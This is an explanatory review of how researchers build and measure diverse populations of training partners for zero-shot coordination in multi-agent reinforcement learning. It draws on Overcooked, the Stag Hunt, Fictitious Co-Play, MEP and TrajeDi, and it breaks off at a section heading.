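# Behavioural diversity in populations of trained partners: how it is measured and why it matters for coordination

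## Cooperating with partners an agent has not trained with

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Engineers usually train agents with the same goal together, and the resulting team can become very good at its task. But its members often do much worse with partners they have not trained with, whether people or agents from a separate training run. This matters wherever machines have to cooperate with people, or with machines from other makers, without practising together first. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of self-driving cars from several firms that meet in traffic every day. A common remedy is to train the agent with a varied population of partners.

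### Games with a shared reward

The standard model is a game in which all players receive the same reward. At each time step every agent observes something of the state of the world and picks an action. The world then moves to a new state and pays out one number, which counts equally for everyone. An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it acts: for each history of what the agent has seen and done, it gives a probability for every possible next action. The *return* of two policies a and b is the total reward they can expect when they play together,

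J(a, b) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

*Self-play* means training or testing an agent with itself, or with the partner that learned alongside it; the self-play score of a is J(a, a). *Cross-play* pairs agents from separate training runs. If the game has two distinct roles, a fair score averages over both ways of handing them out, so Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write the cross-play score of two runs a and b as ½[J(a₁, b₂) + J(b₁, a₂)], where the subscript gives the role. The *best response* to a partner b is the policy that earns the highest return with it:

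BR(b) = argmax over a of J(a, b).

A *convention* is one of several possible ways to do a joint task, each of which works only if both partners follow it. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) gives the example of driving on the right. Drivers who know this rule can avoid oncoming cars without knowing where those cars are going. Driving on the left would work just as well if everyone did it.

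### Two landmarks

A tiny game from Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, shows the difficulty in full. Two agents earn a reward only if they reach the same one of two landmarks, A or B. With a reward of 1, the returns are:

| | Partner goes to A | Partner goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent goes to A** | 1 | 0 |
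| **Agent goes to B** | 0 | 1 |

An agent that always goes to A gets the maximum score of 1 in self-play, but the minimum of 0 with a partner that always goes to B. Self-play training cannot expose this failure because it only covers the diagonal of the table, where both agents make the same choice. If separate training runs settle on A or B with equal chance, two agents from different runs will meet half the time, so their expected cross-play score is 0.5, compared with 1 in self-play.

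Careful reasoning in advance can sometimes close such a gap. Hu and colleagues describe two strangers who must pull the same one of ten identical levers to get a reward of 1, and who match one time in ten. If one lever instead gives 0.9, both strangers can recognise it as the odd one out, choose it and get 0.9 every time. Self-play training maximises reward, so it never settles on that lever. Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, finds it by training each agent with a partner whose view of the game has been randomly relabelled in a way that leaves the rules unchanged.

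Neither of the two landmarks stands out, so the agents can't coordinate by choosing the distinctive one. If both agents choose at once, every policy averages exactly 0.5 against a population in which half the partners go to A and half go to B, because going to A with probability p earns p/2 + (1 − p)/2. But in the version that Rahman and colleagues draw, the agents walk, and a cooperator (the agent that must work with strangers) can see which way its partner is heading and follow. That policy earns the reward with either partner. A cooperator therefore learns something useful from a varied set of partners only if it can tell where a partner is going early enough to react.

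Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, but Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* why that success need not carry over to shared-reward games. When one player's gain is the other's loss, an opponent who departs from perfect play can only raise the agent's score. When the players share a reward, the same departure hurts both. In the paper's example, an agent picks the branch that would give a reward of 8 if its human partner also chose well, but the human chooses badly and the pair gets 1, the lowest possible reward.

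Language models, like agents trained by reinforcement learning, can fail to coordinate with unfamiliar partners. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other must name the animal, for 10 points if right and minus 10 if wrong. The first player can switch a lamp on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the second player sees the animal too. The lamp works perfectly as a signal if both players already agree on which animal "on" means. Strangers have no such agreement, so the sound choice is to remove the wall and take a safe 5 points. Although the prompt explained that the models would face independently built partners, pairs of different models averaged well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro lit the lamp for a cat while GPT-5.2 took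 the light to mean a dog, and each model described its own interpretation as the usual or natural one in its written reasoning. Later models were not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

### Overcooked

Most experiments on partner populations use a richer game, which Carroll and colleagues built as a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks move around a small kitchen grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry the dish to a serving counter. Each soup they serve earns the team 20 points, and they repeat the process to earn as many points as they can before time runs out. Each cook has six actions: four moves, standing still, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. Both cooks see the whole kitchen.

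The kitchen comes in five standard layouts, which pose rather different problems. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately on each layout and measured how each agent scored when paired with itself and with the others. They then repeated the training with one change, described below the table.

| Layout | What the cooks have to sort out | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play after the change |
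|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Not colliding in a small shared space | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Which jobs suit each side of a divided kitchen | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | Getting round a narrow loop without blocking each other | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | Handing items across a counter | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter or carrying them round | 163 | 59 | 140 |

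In the first two layouts, agents that have not trained together do as well as training partners. In Counter Circuit they score about a third as much, roughly three soups instead of eight. The last column suggests that clashing conventions explain only part of this loss. For those runs, Gessler and colleagues collected situations that arose when different agents played together and used them as starting points for further self-play. The agents still never trained with each other, so they could not agree on a convention, but most of the lost score came back. Many failures therefore happen because an agent reaches a situation it never met in training, such as a plate on an unusual counter, and has not learned how to continue. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is a poor test of coordination itself. This fits the results in Forced Coordination very well, where the gap between self-play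 and cross-play shrank from 61 points to 8. It fits those in Coordination Ring less well. Self-play scores rose there too, but 71 points of the original 118-point gap remained, perhaps because the ring has two equally good strategies.

Layouts also differ in whether they require two cooks. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can deliver anything alone, because one side of the kitchen has the ingredients and dishes and the other has the pots and the serving counter (*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026). In Asymmetric Advantages, each player can complete the whole process in a separate area (*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, 2023). In Counter Circuit, teamwork helps but isn't required. Biswas, Palod and colleagues warn in *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) that a good score in such kitchens can hide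 a lack of cooperation, since one cook (often the human) may make up for an idle partner. They counted how often one player's action set up a useful action by the other. Teams with leading agents had consistently low counts, and the counts did not always move with the reward.

A kitchen layout that needs both cooks may still require little adaptation. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for this kind of cooperation, found that Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages both fail to separate good training methods from bad ones, and that plain self-play does well in each. If there is essentially one sensible way to hand over an onion, an agent can work with any competent partner without adapting. An average over all five layouts can therefore depend heavily on those where the choice of partners hardly matters.

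### The two-stage recipe

Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents did far worse when paired with a model of human play than with themselves, and that the gap was smaller but still present with real people. To address this, they trained agents with a model learned from recorded human games. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) proposed Fictitious Co-Play, a two-stage method that needs no such recordings and has become the usual template.

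In the first stage, Strouse and colleagues built the partner population by training 32 agents in self-play. The agents differed only in the random initialisation of their networks, and the hope was that separate runs would settle on different conventions. They kept three copies of each agent: one untrained, one from when it reached half its final reward, and one from the end of training. These copies represent partners of low, medium and high skill, and they required no extra training.

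The second stage freezes these partners, so that they no longer learn, and trains a single cooperator with them. Freezing matters. If the partners went on learning, they could adjust to the cooperator, and the whole group might drift towards one shared way of playing. With frozen partners all the adjusting falls to the cooperator. For a population of K partners π₁, …, π_K, the cooperator's policy π should maximise its average return,

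(1/K) · [ J(π, π₁) + J(π, π₂) + … + J(π, π_K) ].

The policy with the highest average score across equally sampled partners is the best response to the population as a whole, but it need not be the best response to any one member. Sriraman and colleagues note that a cooperator may score lower with a given partner than a specialist would, because it spends part of the game finding out who its partner is. Maximising the average can also lead a cooperator to ignore a rare partner. If nine partners go to A and one goes to B, an agent that always walks to A scores 0.9 on average. Some methods therefore sample partners unequally. For instance, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, sample partners more often when the cooperator is doing badly with them.

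The goal is a high return with *held-out partners*, whom the cooperator meets only in testing, and this formula does not measure that. The designer has to choose the training population without knowing who those partners will be. Rahman and colleagues define the task as finding the training population whose best response scores highest with an unknown set of test partners. They also require that, for every test partner, at least one policy can reach a decent return. This excludes partners who make cooperation impossible, such as one who never moves out of a doorway.

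Two research traditions study how an agent can cooperate with partners it has not trained with. Ad hoc teamwork began with a challenge that Peter Stone and colleagues posed in 2010. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) describes its goal as an agent that can join capable teammates of any origin without control over their policies. In zero-shot coordination, as Hu and colleagues first framed it, separate designers agree beforehand on a training method but not on a policy, so the partners are also prepared to work with agents they have not met. The distinction has since blurred, and much of the work on partner populations now uses "zero-shot coordination" for any cooperation with a new partner without further training.

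### What researchers disagree about

The method depends on the population of training partners, and independent self-play runs tend to produce a less varied population than their number suggests. Almost everyone wants more variety, but they disagree about what should vary.

Researchers disagree about which differences between partners matter. Ten partners could walk to landmark A by ten different routes, and a measure based on their movements would rate them as varied, but a cooperator trained with them would learn only to go to A. Rahman and colleagues conclude that partners should differ in the response they require. Teiletche and colleagues raise a similar problem, noting that two chefs may take different paths through a kitchen while both only carry onions. They propose looking for differences that a person would describe in words.

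Suppose a kitchen stocks both onions and tomatoes, and a human player dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows a Fictitious Co-Play agent adding onions to the soup anyway, so the team delivers worthless mixed orders. All the agent's training partners had pursued the game's own reward, and onion soup was the best way to earn it. A search for different ways of scoring well may never produce a partner that simply likes tomatoes, in which case someone would have to add that preference deliberately.

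Researchers also disagree about whether a diverse population is enough. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, also want diverse partners but argue that any population fixed in advance covers too little of what partners might do. They argue that training should keep producing competent partners that the current cooperator still works poorly with. Ni and colleagues also start with a diverse population but find the weakness in the second stage, training the cooperator. In their experiments, a single best response to a large, varied population tended to play in the same middling way with every partner, and adding partners made it harder for the cooperator to learn to adapt.

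## Why self-play produces so few distinct behaviours

Fictitious Co-Play relies on chance to vary its partners, but this produces only some kinds of variety. In Hu and colleagues' lever game, separate self-play runs will settle on different levers among the nine that pay 1, only because of their random starts, and no run will settle on the tenth, which pays 0.9.

Variation between runs causes trouble when agents from different runs have to play together, but the designer of a partner population wants this variation. The more serious problem for a population is that no partner chooses the tenth lever, so a cooperator gets no practice with partners who do.

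### The easiest solution to reach

All the runs in a self-play population maximise the same reward with the same learning algorithm. The algorithm improves behaviour in small steps, making an action more likely if it has led to more reward, so the solution a run reaches depends on where it starts. If 95% of starting points lead to one solution, about 95% of runs will find it, regardless of how many other solutions exist or how good they are.

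Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, work this out for the Stag Hunt, a game that goes back to Rousseau. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. With the example payoffs in the paper, a hunter receives:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
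|---|---|---|
| **Hunter hunts stag** | 4 | −10 |
| **Hunter hunts hare** | 3 | 1 |

If both hunters choose stag, neither gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for both to choose hare, which gives each of them only 1 but carries no risk of losing 10.

Suppose the partner hunts stag with probability q. Hunting stag then gives an average reward of 4q − 10(1 − q), and hunting hare gives 3q + (1 − q). The difference is 12q − 11, so stag is the better choice only if q is above 11/12, or about 92%. A learner that follows this difference hunts stag more often when q is above this threshold and less often when q is below it. Most learners start with a partner that hunts stag well below 92% of the time, so they shift towards hare, which makes stag an even worse choice for the partner.

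If the starting probabilities, p and q, are random numbers between 0 and 1, the pair can reach the stag only if at least one of them starts above 11/12. Tang and colleagues use this to prove that the chance of success is at most 1 − (11/12)², or 16%. With small learning steps, the actual chance is far smaller. In that case p changes at the rate 12q − 11 and q at the rate 12p − 11, so their sum changes at the rate 12(p + q) − 22. The sum rises only if it starts above 22/12, which happens in one random start out of 72. When Tang and colleagues ran PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on versions of the game with penalties from 5 to 100, it rarely reached the stag, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

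The hunters have separate payoffs, whereas the two cooks in Overcooked share one reward. If each hunter instead receives the sum of both payoffs, the threshold falls from 11/12 to 3/8, and in the same calculation 72% of random starts lead to the stag. The other 28% still lead to the safe solution, which nearly all runs reached with separate payoffs.

In longer games, a shared reward may not be enough for agents to find the best strategy. Tang and colleagues tested this in Monster-Hunt, where two agents on a small grid can eat apples for 2 points each or face a monster that walks towards whichever of them is closer. If they catch it together, each agent gets 5 points, but an agent that meets it alone loses 2. An agent that still moves more or less at random will usually meet the monster alone, so apples look better. Training with a shared reward produced a strategy clearly worse than the best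 one available. Neither running many copies in parallel nor giving agents a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations improved the result.

### Changing the reward instead of the seed

The method that did find the better strategy is reward randomisation. It trains each pair of agents on a version of the game with randomly drawn payoffs, and then scores the resulting strategies in the original game. In the Stag Hunt, Tang and colleagues draw all four payoffs between −1 and 1. Each run then has at least a 40% chance of ending with both hunters choosing stag, however dangerous the stag is in the original game, so N runs find it with a probability of at least

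1 − 0.6ᴺ.

Ten such runs succeed more than 99% of the time, whereas ten ordinary runs would succeed about 13% of the time by the calculation above. The learning algorithm and the random starts are the same in both cases, which is good evidence that the reward causes ordinary runs to learn similar behaviours.

In Monster-Hunt, the method varies the rewards for catching the monster together, getting an apple and meeting the monster alone. When apples gave no reward and meeting the monster alone carried no penalty, the two agents learned to stand together in one cell and wait for the monster. With further training in the original game, they learned a better strategy, which was to meet first and then walk towards the monster side by side.

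Tang and colleagues also used a two-player version of the online game Agar.io, where players are cells that grow by eating smaller ones. In a variant without a penalty for losing mass, neither parallel runs (which scored 3.3) nor an exploration bonus (3.2) produced any cooperation. Reward randomisation scored 8.9 and found strategies that few designers would have thought of, such as a small cell waiting in a corner for its partner to eat it. In the standard variant, though, parallel runs cooperated 1.9 times per game, almost as often as reward randomisation (2.0), so training without randomised rewards doesn't always settle on the safe solution. Even populations trained on random rewards typically contained only a few distinct strategies, so Tang and colleagues saw no need to keep every member when they used them as training partners.

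### Rewards for intermediate steps

A cook who moves at random will almost never complete a soup, since that takes a long chain of correct steps. Designers therefore often add small rewards for the intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping. This speeds up learning, but it also pushes every training run toward the same behaviour.

Teiletche and colleagues looked for this kind of uniformity in a large Overcooked kitchen that rewarded each completed step. They trained five populations of four self-play agents, paired each agent with itself and counted what the pair did. On average, the 20 agents divided their work as follows:

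| Step | Share of all steps |
|---|---|
| Fetch an onion | 44% |
| Put an onion in the pot | 36% |
| Start the pot | 6% |
| Fetch a dish | 10% |
| Scoop the soup | 3% |
| Serve the soup | 0% |

All 20 agents fetched onions at least as often as they did any other step, and none of them served soup. Fictitious Co-Play has the same problem because the earlier copies it adds come from the same runs and differ mainly in skill.

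A cooperator trained with such partners always has someone to bring the onions, so it doesn't learn to bring them itself. Teiletche and colleagues paired cooperators with a scripted partner that only fetched dishes and served soup. The cooperators trained on the self-play and Fictitious Co-Play populations put no onions in the pot, and the team scored 0. With another scripted partner, which filled the pots but never started them, the self-play cooperator fetched a dish 22 times per game on average and never started a pot.

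The step rewards are a plausible cause, since fetching an onion is the first step in the chain and the one a beginner will find by chance soonest, but Teiletche and colleagues did not train a comparison population without them. The agents also look undertrained, since two copies of any competent agent must do every job between them, including serving. The result is therefore strong evidence about populations of weak players. Competent agents could still lack variety, but only in how they divide and order the jobs, because no job could be missing.

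### Different seeds, similar plans

For more capable agents, the main evidence comes from an appendix to *ZSC-Eval*. Wang and colleagues compared populations that differed in their random seeds, training settings and network architectures, all trained with an entropy bonus, which rewards variety in actions across the population. They counted events such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and reduced the counts to two dimensions for a plot. The populations behaved much alike. Two pools of plain self-play agents with different seeds also looked alike, which is a problem for any test that trains a cooperator on one such pool and uses the other as "unseen" partners.

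This fits the account above, because a new seed changes where learning starts and a new architecture changes how the network computes its actions, but neither changes what the game rewards. The entropy bonus alters the reward, but agents can get it just by taking different routes to the same pot.

The evidence is limited, though, because Wang and colleagues give a plot but no measure of how far the populations overlap. Event counts also omit details such as which way a cook walks around the kitchen or which counter holds the onions. The plot covers two kitchens, Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues' cross-play scores suggest that the similarity is probably real in Asymmetric Advantages, where agents from separate runs worked together without losing score. In Counter Circuit they did lose score, so agents there may well fetch and deliver equally often and still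 get in each other's way.

Partners varied more in the same plot when Wang and colleagues trained them with extra rewards or penalties for particular events. This again suggests that the reward is the reason self-play produces so few distinct behaviours, although some of the spread arises because the plot counts the same events that those rewards target.

### Games in which separate runs diverge

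In some games, changing only the seed can produce a different convention. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) studies a tiny three-player version of the card game Hanabi. Chance deals hand A or hand B with equal probability, and only the first player sees it. This player then chooses one of two signals, and the other two players each guess the hand. Everyone gets 1 if both guesses are right and 0 otherwise.

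Either signal can stand for either hand. MacQueen and Wright trained 30 self-play runs that differed only in their random starting values, and some runs settled on one code and some on the other. A player moved from its training partners to players from other runs could lose up to about 1, the entire reward. They used counterfactual regret minimisation, a technique from computer poker that uses no neural network, so the result doesn't automatically carry over to the agents in Overcooked. But the reason for the split doesn't depend on the method. Swapping the names of the signals leaves the game unchanged, so nothing in the reward favours one code, and the random starting values determine which one a run settles on.

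MacQueen and Wright, by contrast, found that separate runs produced noticeably different strategies in a three-player version of Leduc poker, a small poker game with eight cards. In each batch of 30, the two most different strategies placed around a fifth of their probability on different courses of play. Yet no player lost more than about 0.01 by facing strategies from other runs. Poker is competitive, so this result is not direct evidence about cooperation, but it shows that strategies from separate runs can differ without needing different partners.

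Teiletche and colleagues' landmark game resembles Tiny Hanabi. Two agents score if they meet at any one of four equally good landmarks. Again there were five populations of four self-play agents. Each population covered 2.8 landmarks on average, close to the 2.73 expected if four agents picked landmarks at random. In one population, all four agents chose the west. Teiletche and colleagues describe this as collapse, but the results show little sign of a pull towards one solution. Over all 20 agents, the favourite landmark was east for four, north for three, west for seven and south for six. Even without such a pull, four runs are too few to cover four options reliably.

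### When more runs help

For k equally attractive conventions, n independent runs will cover on average

k · [1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ]

of them. With four landmarks and the 32 runs that Strouse and colleagues used, the chance of missing even one landmark is below 1 in 2,000. In games like this, where the solutions are interchangeable, separate runs differ arbitrarily and a designer can get enough variety just by training more of them.

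More runs help much less when some solutions earn higher rewards than others or are easier to learn. In the Stag Hunt with separate payoffs, one start in 72 leads to the stag, so 32 runs have only about a 36% chance of producing at least one pair of stag hunters. Some partners, such as the cook who refuses to touch onions, will never appear however many runs are done.

In a realistic kitchen where cooks can go round a ring in either direction, separate runs may settle on different directions without any of them producing a cook with unusual tastes or a habit of doing only one job. Adding seeds would then give more examples of cooks going each way, but still none with those tastes or habits. Wang and colleagues found that enlarging the Fictitious Co-Play population from 24 to 36 partners did not improve the cooperator, which they attribute to the method having no mechanism for making new partners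 different from the old ones.

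## The view that partners should differ in what they do

Because extra seeds add so little variety, many researchers measure how differently partners behave, then select or train partners that score highly. The most direct measures compare the actions partners take, the course of their games and how well they play.

The argument for these measures is that a more varied population prepares a cooperator for more kinds of partner. A cooperator practises only in the situations that come up in its training games, and these depend largely on how its partners behave. If the population covers more actions, courses of play and levels of skill, a new partner is more likely to resemble one that the cooperator has already learned to work with. In *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2023) reason that a more diverse population is more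 likely to include most of what humans do, so an unusual human move should disrupt the cooperator's play less.

Zhao and colleagues also derive a guarantee for the case where a new partner is very close to a training partner. A simple version shows how close it has to be. Suppose that in every situation the two partners' action probabilities overlap except for a share ε. One can then match up their games so that they stay identical for T steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. If returns lie between 0 and R, the cooperator's average return with the new partner is lower by at most

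[1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ] · R.

In a 400-step game of Overcooked, ε = 0.001 limits the loss to 33% of the maximum return. With ε = 0.01 the limit is 98%, which guarantees almost nothing. People surely differ from any simulated partner by more than 1%, so the case for coverage depends on cooperators coping with partners who only roughly resemble those they trained with. Gessler and colleagues' results in Counter Circuit give some reason to expect this, because practice starting from the situations that unfamiliar partners create recovered most of the lost score.

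These measures are also convenient because a designer can compute them from the partners' behaviour alone, without knowing which conventions a game allows or training a best response to every partner.

### Comparing actions in the same situation

Most action measures use a set of states from recorded games and compare how likely each agent in the population is to take each action in those states.

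*Expected action variation*, from McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, is the average, over all states s and all pairs of agents i and j, of

½ · Σₐ |πᵢ(a|s) − πⱼ(a|s)|,

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. If one agent goes left 80% of the time and another 30%, and both otherwise go right, the value for that state is ½ · (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The factor ½, which the published pseudocode leaves out, keeps the measure between 0 and 1. McKee and colleagues describe it as the probability that two randomly chosen agents act differently in the same state. That is accurate only for agents that don't randomise. Two identical agents that each toss a coin will act differently half the time, yet their expected action variation is 0.

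Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, also average over pairs, but use a distance suited to continuous actions such as a robot's speed. Their Wasserstein distance depends on how far one would have to shift the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. Two robots that always drive at 1.0 and 1.1 metres per second are 0.1 apart by this distance, whereas the formula above would give them the maximum difference of 1. If d(i, j) is the average Wasserstein distance between agents i and j over the recorded observations, the System Neural Diversity of n agents is

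SND = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ d(i, j), summed over all pairs i < j.

Bettini and colleagues designed SND for robots working in one team, and it suits a partner population less well. In a task where every agent headed for its own goal, SND was 1.51 with two agents and 1.43 with eight, although eight different partners would give a cooperator much more to practise with than two. Hierarchic social entropy, an older robotics measure, rose from 1.51 to 5.21 over the same range. It sorts the agents into clusters at every level of similarity and adds up how evenly they spread across the clusters. When the agents shared only two goals, SND fell from 1.49 with two agents to 0.81 with eight, even though the larger team covered the same two behaviours. Bettini and colleagues want this drop because it signals redundancy. Expected action variation is also an average over pairs, so it too can stay level as distinct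 partners are added and fall as duplicates are added.

Averaging over states also causes problems. While a soup cooks for 20 steps, one cook may shuffle left and right and another may stand still, and each of those steps counts as much as the step at which a cook decides which pot to fill. An agent may also behave arbitrarily in states it would never reach by itself, and this behaviour then counts as diversity. Bettini and colleagues warn against evaluating agents on observations they did not encounter in training, but a pool of states from many different agents is likely to contain such observations.

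### Entropy, and how MEP trains for it

Zhao and colleagues' method, Maximum Entropy Population-based training or MEP, avoids comparing pairs. It averages the n partners' policies,

π̄(a|s) = (1/n) · [π₁(a|s) + … + πₙ(a|s)],

and measures the entropy of the result,

H(π̄) = −Σₐ π̄(a|s) log π̄(a|s),

with natural logarithms. Entropy is 0 if one action is certain. With the six actions of Overcooked it is at most log 6, or about 1.79, when all six are equally likely. Zhao and colleagues started from another quantity, the agents' average entropy plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. This divergence becomes infinite if one agent sometimes takes an action that another never takes, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the population. The entropy of the average policy has neither problem, and they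 prove that it never exceeds the original quantity.

The weakness of this measure is that it combines two different things:

H(π̄) = average of H(πᵢ) + JSD(π₁, …, πₙ).

The average of H(πᵢ) is how random the individual agents are. The other term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is how much they differ from one another. For two agents that can only go left or right, the measures compare as follows:

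| Population | Expected action variation | Entropy of the average policy | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One always goes left, one always right | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Both toss a coin | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Both always go left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer who looks only at the entropy can't tell two specialists from two copies of the same erratic agent.

MEP builds the entropy into the reward. At each step of training, the method picks a member of the population at random to play with a copy of itself. The member receives

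r(s, a) − α log π̄(a|s),

where r is the game's own reward and α sets the size of the bonus. An action that the population takes half the time earns a bonus of 0.69α, and one that it takes once in a hundred times earns 4.6α. Members therefore gain by doing what the others rarely do, as long as it doesn't cost them too much of the game's reward. Averaged over the population's actions, the bonus is exactly α times the entropy. After this stage, Zhao and colleagues train a cooperator with the finished population, pairing it more often with the partners it finds difficult. *Beyond Partner Diversity* takes up the same idea for whole teams: *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) compares agents that hold the same position in different teams, and caps the bonus for very rare actions.

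In Counter Circuit, the bonus raised entropy from 0.988 without it to 1.791 with α at 0.04 or 0.05. But 1.791 is almost exactly log 6, the maximum for six actions, so the average policy must have chosen all six about equally often in practically every state. The agents could in principle have each favoured different actions and produced this even split together, but it is much more likely that they were acting largely at random, which would make them poor examples of distinct strategies. The increase was smaller in most of the other kitchens (from 0.971 to 1.127 in Cramped Room, for instance). Based on videos, Zhao and colleagues describe the agents trained with the bonus as less synchronised and less predictable. One threw an onion into a random spot, and one passed two plates in a row.

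### The closest pair

Subtracting the individual randomness leaves the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used this to compare populations of eight agents. They pooled the agents' self-play games, computed every agent's action probabilities in each state, and averaged the divergence over states. They also reported the divergence of the two most similar agents,

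min JSD(πᵢ, πⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j.

For populations built by Fictitious Co-Play and MEP they found:

| Layout | Fictitious Co-Play, all eight | Fictitious Co-Play, closest pair | MEP, all eight | MEP, closest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.242 | 0.067 | 0.370 | 0.069 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.384 | 0.152 | 0.409 | 0.124 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.377 | 0.137 | 0.366 | 0.136 |
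| Cramped Room | 0.261 | 0.104 | 0.336 | 0.120 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.281 | 0.112 | 0.200 | 0.005 |

MEP trains for diversity and Fictitious Co-Play does not, yet MEP's population was clearly more diverse in only two of the five kitchens. In Forced Coordination it was less diverse, and two of its members were nearly identical. This would be expected if MEP's agents had earned part of their bonus by each acting randomly, which the divergence does not count. The table gives no error estimates, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

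The distance between the closest pair of agents is worth reporting because averages hide duplicates. Eight agents form 28 pairs, so if two agents are identical and the rest are equally far apart, the average distance falls by less than 4%, while the smallest distance falls to zero. But the smallest distance depends only on those two agents, so a hundred very different partners plus one copy would also score zero. Zhang and colleagues infer from the low values that the policies trained for diversity had converged on a few conventions. One close pair is weak evidence for that, since the other six agents may all differ.

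### Comparing whole games

Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compare whole *trajectories*, that is, complete records of the states and actions in a game. A good action often depends on what happened earlier, which measures based on a single state can miss. Their method is known as TrajeDi. It starts from the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the partners' distributions over trajectories,

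JSD = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σ_τ P(τ|πᵢ) log [P(τ|πᵢ) / P̄(τ)],

where P(τ|πᵢ) is the probability that agent i produces trajectory τ, and P̄ is the average over the n agents. The value is 0 if all agents produce the same trajectories equally often. It reaches its maximum, log n, if no two agents ever produce the same one.

That maximum is too easy to reach. Suppose two agents never randomise and differ in only one action in a 400-step game. They never produce the same trajectory, so they score log 2, just like two agents with nothing in common. Lupu and colleagues therefore add a parameter γ between 0 and 1 (separate from the discount factor for rewards) that controls how much of the surrounding game counts at each step. For agent i and step t they compute

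δᵢ,ₜ(τ) = product over all steps u of πᵢ(aᵤ|sᵤ) raised to the power γ^|t − u|,

and their measure is

JSD_γ = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σ_τ P(τ|πᵢ) · (1/T) · Σₜ log [δᵢ,ₜ(τ) / δ̄ₜ(τ)],

where δ̄ₜ is the average of δᵢ,ₜ over the agents. With γ = 1 this is the divergence between whole trajectories. With γ = 0 only the action at step t counts, and the two agents above score log 2 divided by 400, or about 0.002. Lowering γ thus reduces the credit for a single stray action, but it doesn't separate important actions from trivial ones. One decisive choice between two landmarks would also score 0.002 if everything else stayed the same.

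TrajeDi trains the partners and the cooperator c together, to maximise

Σᵢ [J(c, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ, πᵢ)] + J(c, c) + α · JSD_γ.

The partners must therefore play well with themselves and differ from one another, and a single cooperator must still be able to do well with all of them. A small game shows how these demands interact. One player picks one of ten rows and the other picks one of ten columns. Column 1 earns a reward of 1 with either row 1 or row 2. Each of rows 3 to 10 earns 1 only with the column of the same number, and at most 0.02 with any other. Two partners who settle on rows 3 and 7 differ, but no cooperator can earn the full reward with both, while two who settle on row 3 allow a cooperator to do so but don't differ. The partners meet both demands only if they settle on rows 1 and 2 and the cooperator chooses column 1. Lupu and colleagues trained 50 such pairs of partners, each with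 its own cooperator, and the cooperators scored as well with one another as with themselves. Cooperators trained without the diversity term did only slightly better than chance.

The two partners in that solution choose different rows, but the cooperator can answer both with column 1. The experiment thus shows that diversity can steer training towards a convention that works with different partners, but not that it teaches a cooperator to adapt, because this game doesn't require adaptation. In the full paper of the same title, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) applied the method to the card game Hanabi, where it improved cross-play scores over both independent self-play agents and cooperators trained with ordinary populations.

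Later researchers have changed the procedure. In their ZSC-Eval benchmark, Wang and colleagues first train the population for divergence and then train a cooperator with it, as in Fictitious Co-Play. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) trains a separate TrajeDi population for each of several reward schemes and chooses each action by a vote among the resulting cooperators. Using several schemes also addresses the tendency of a single set of step rewards to push all partners towards the same habits.

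### Differences in skill

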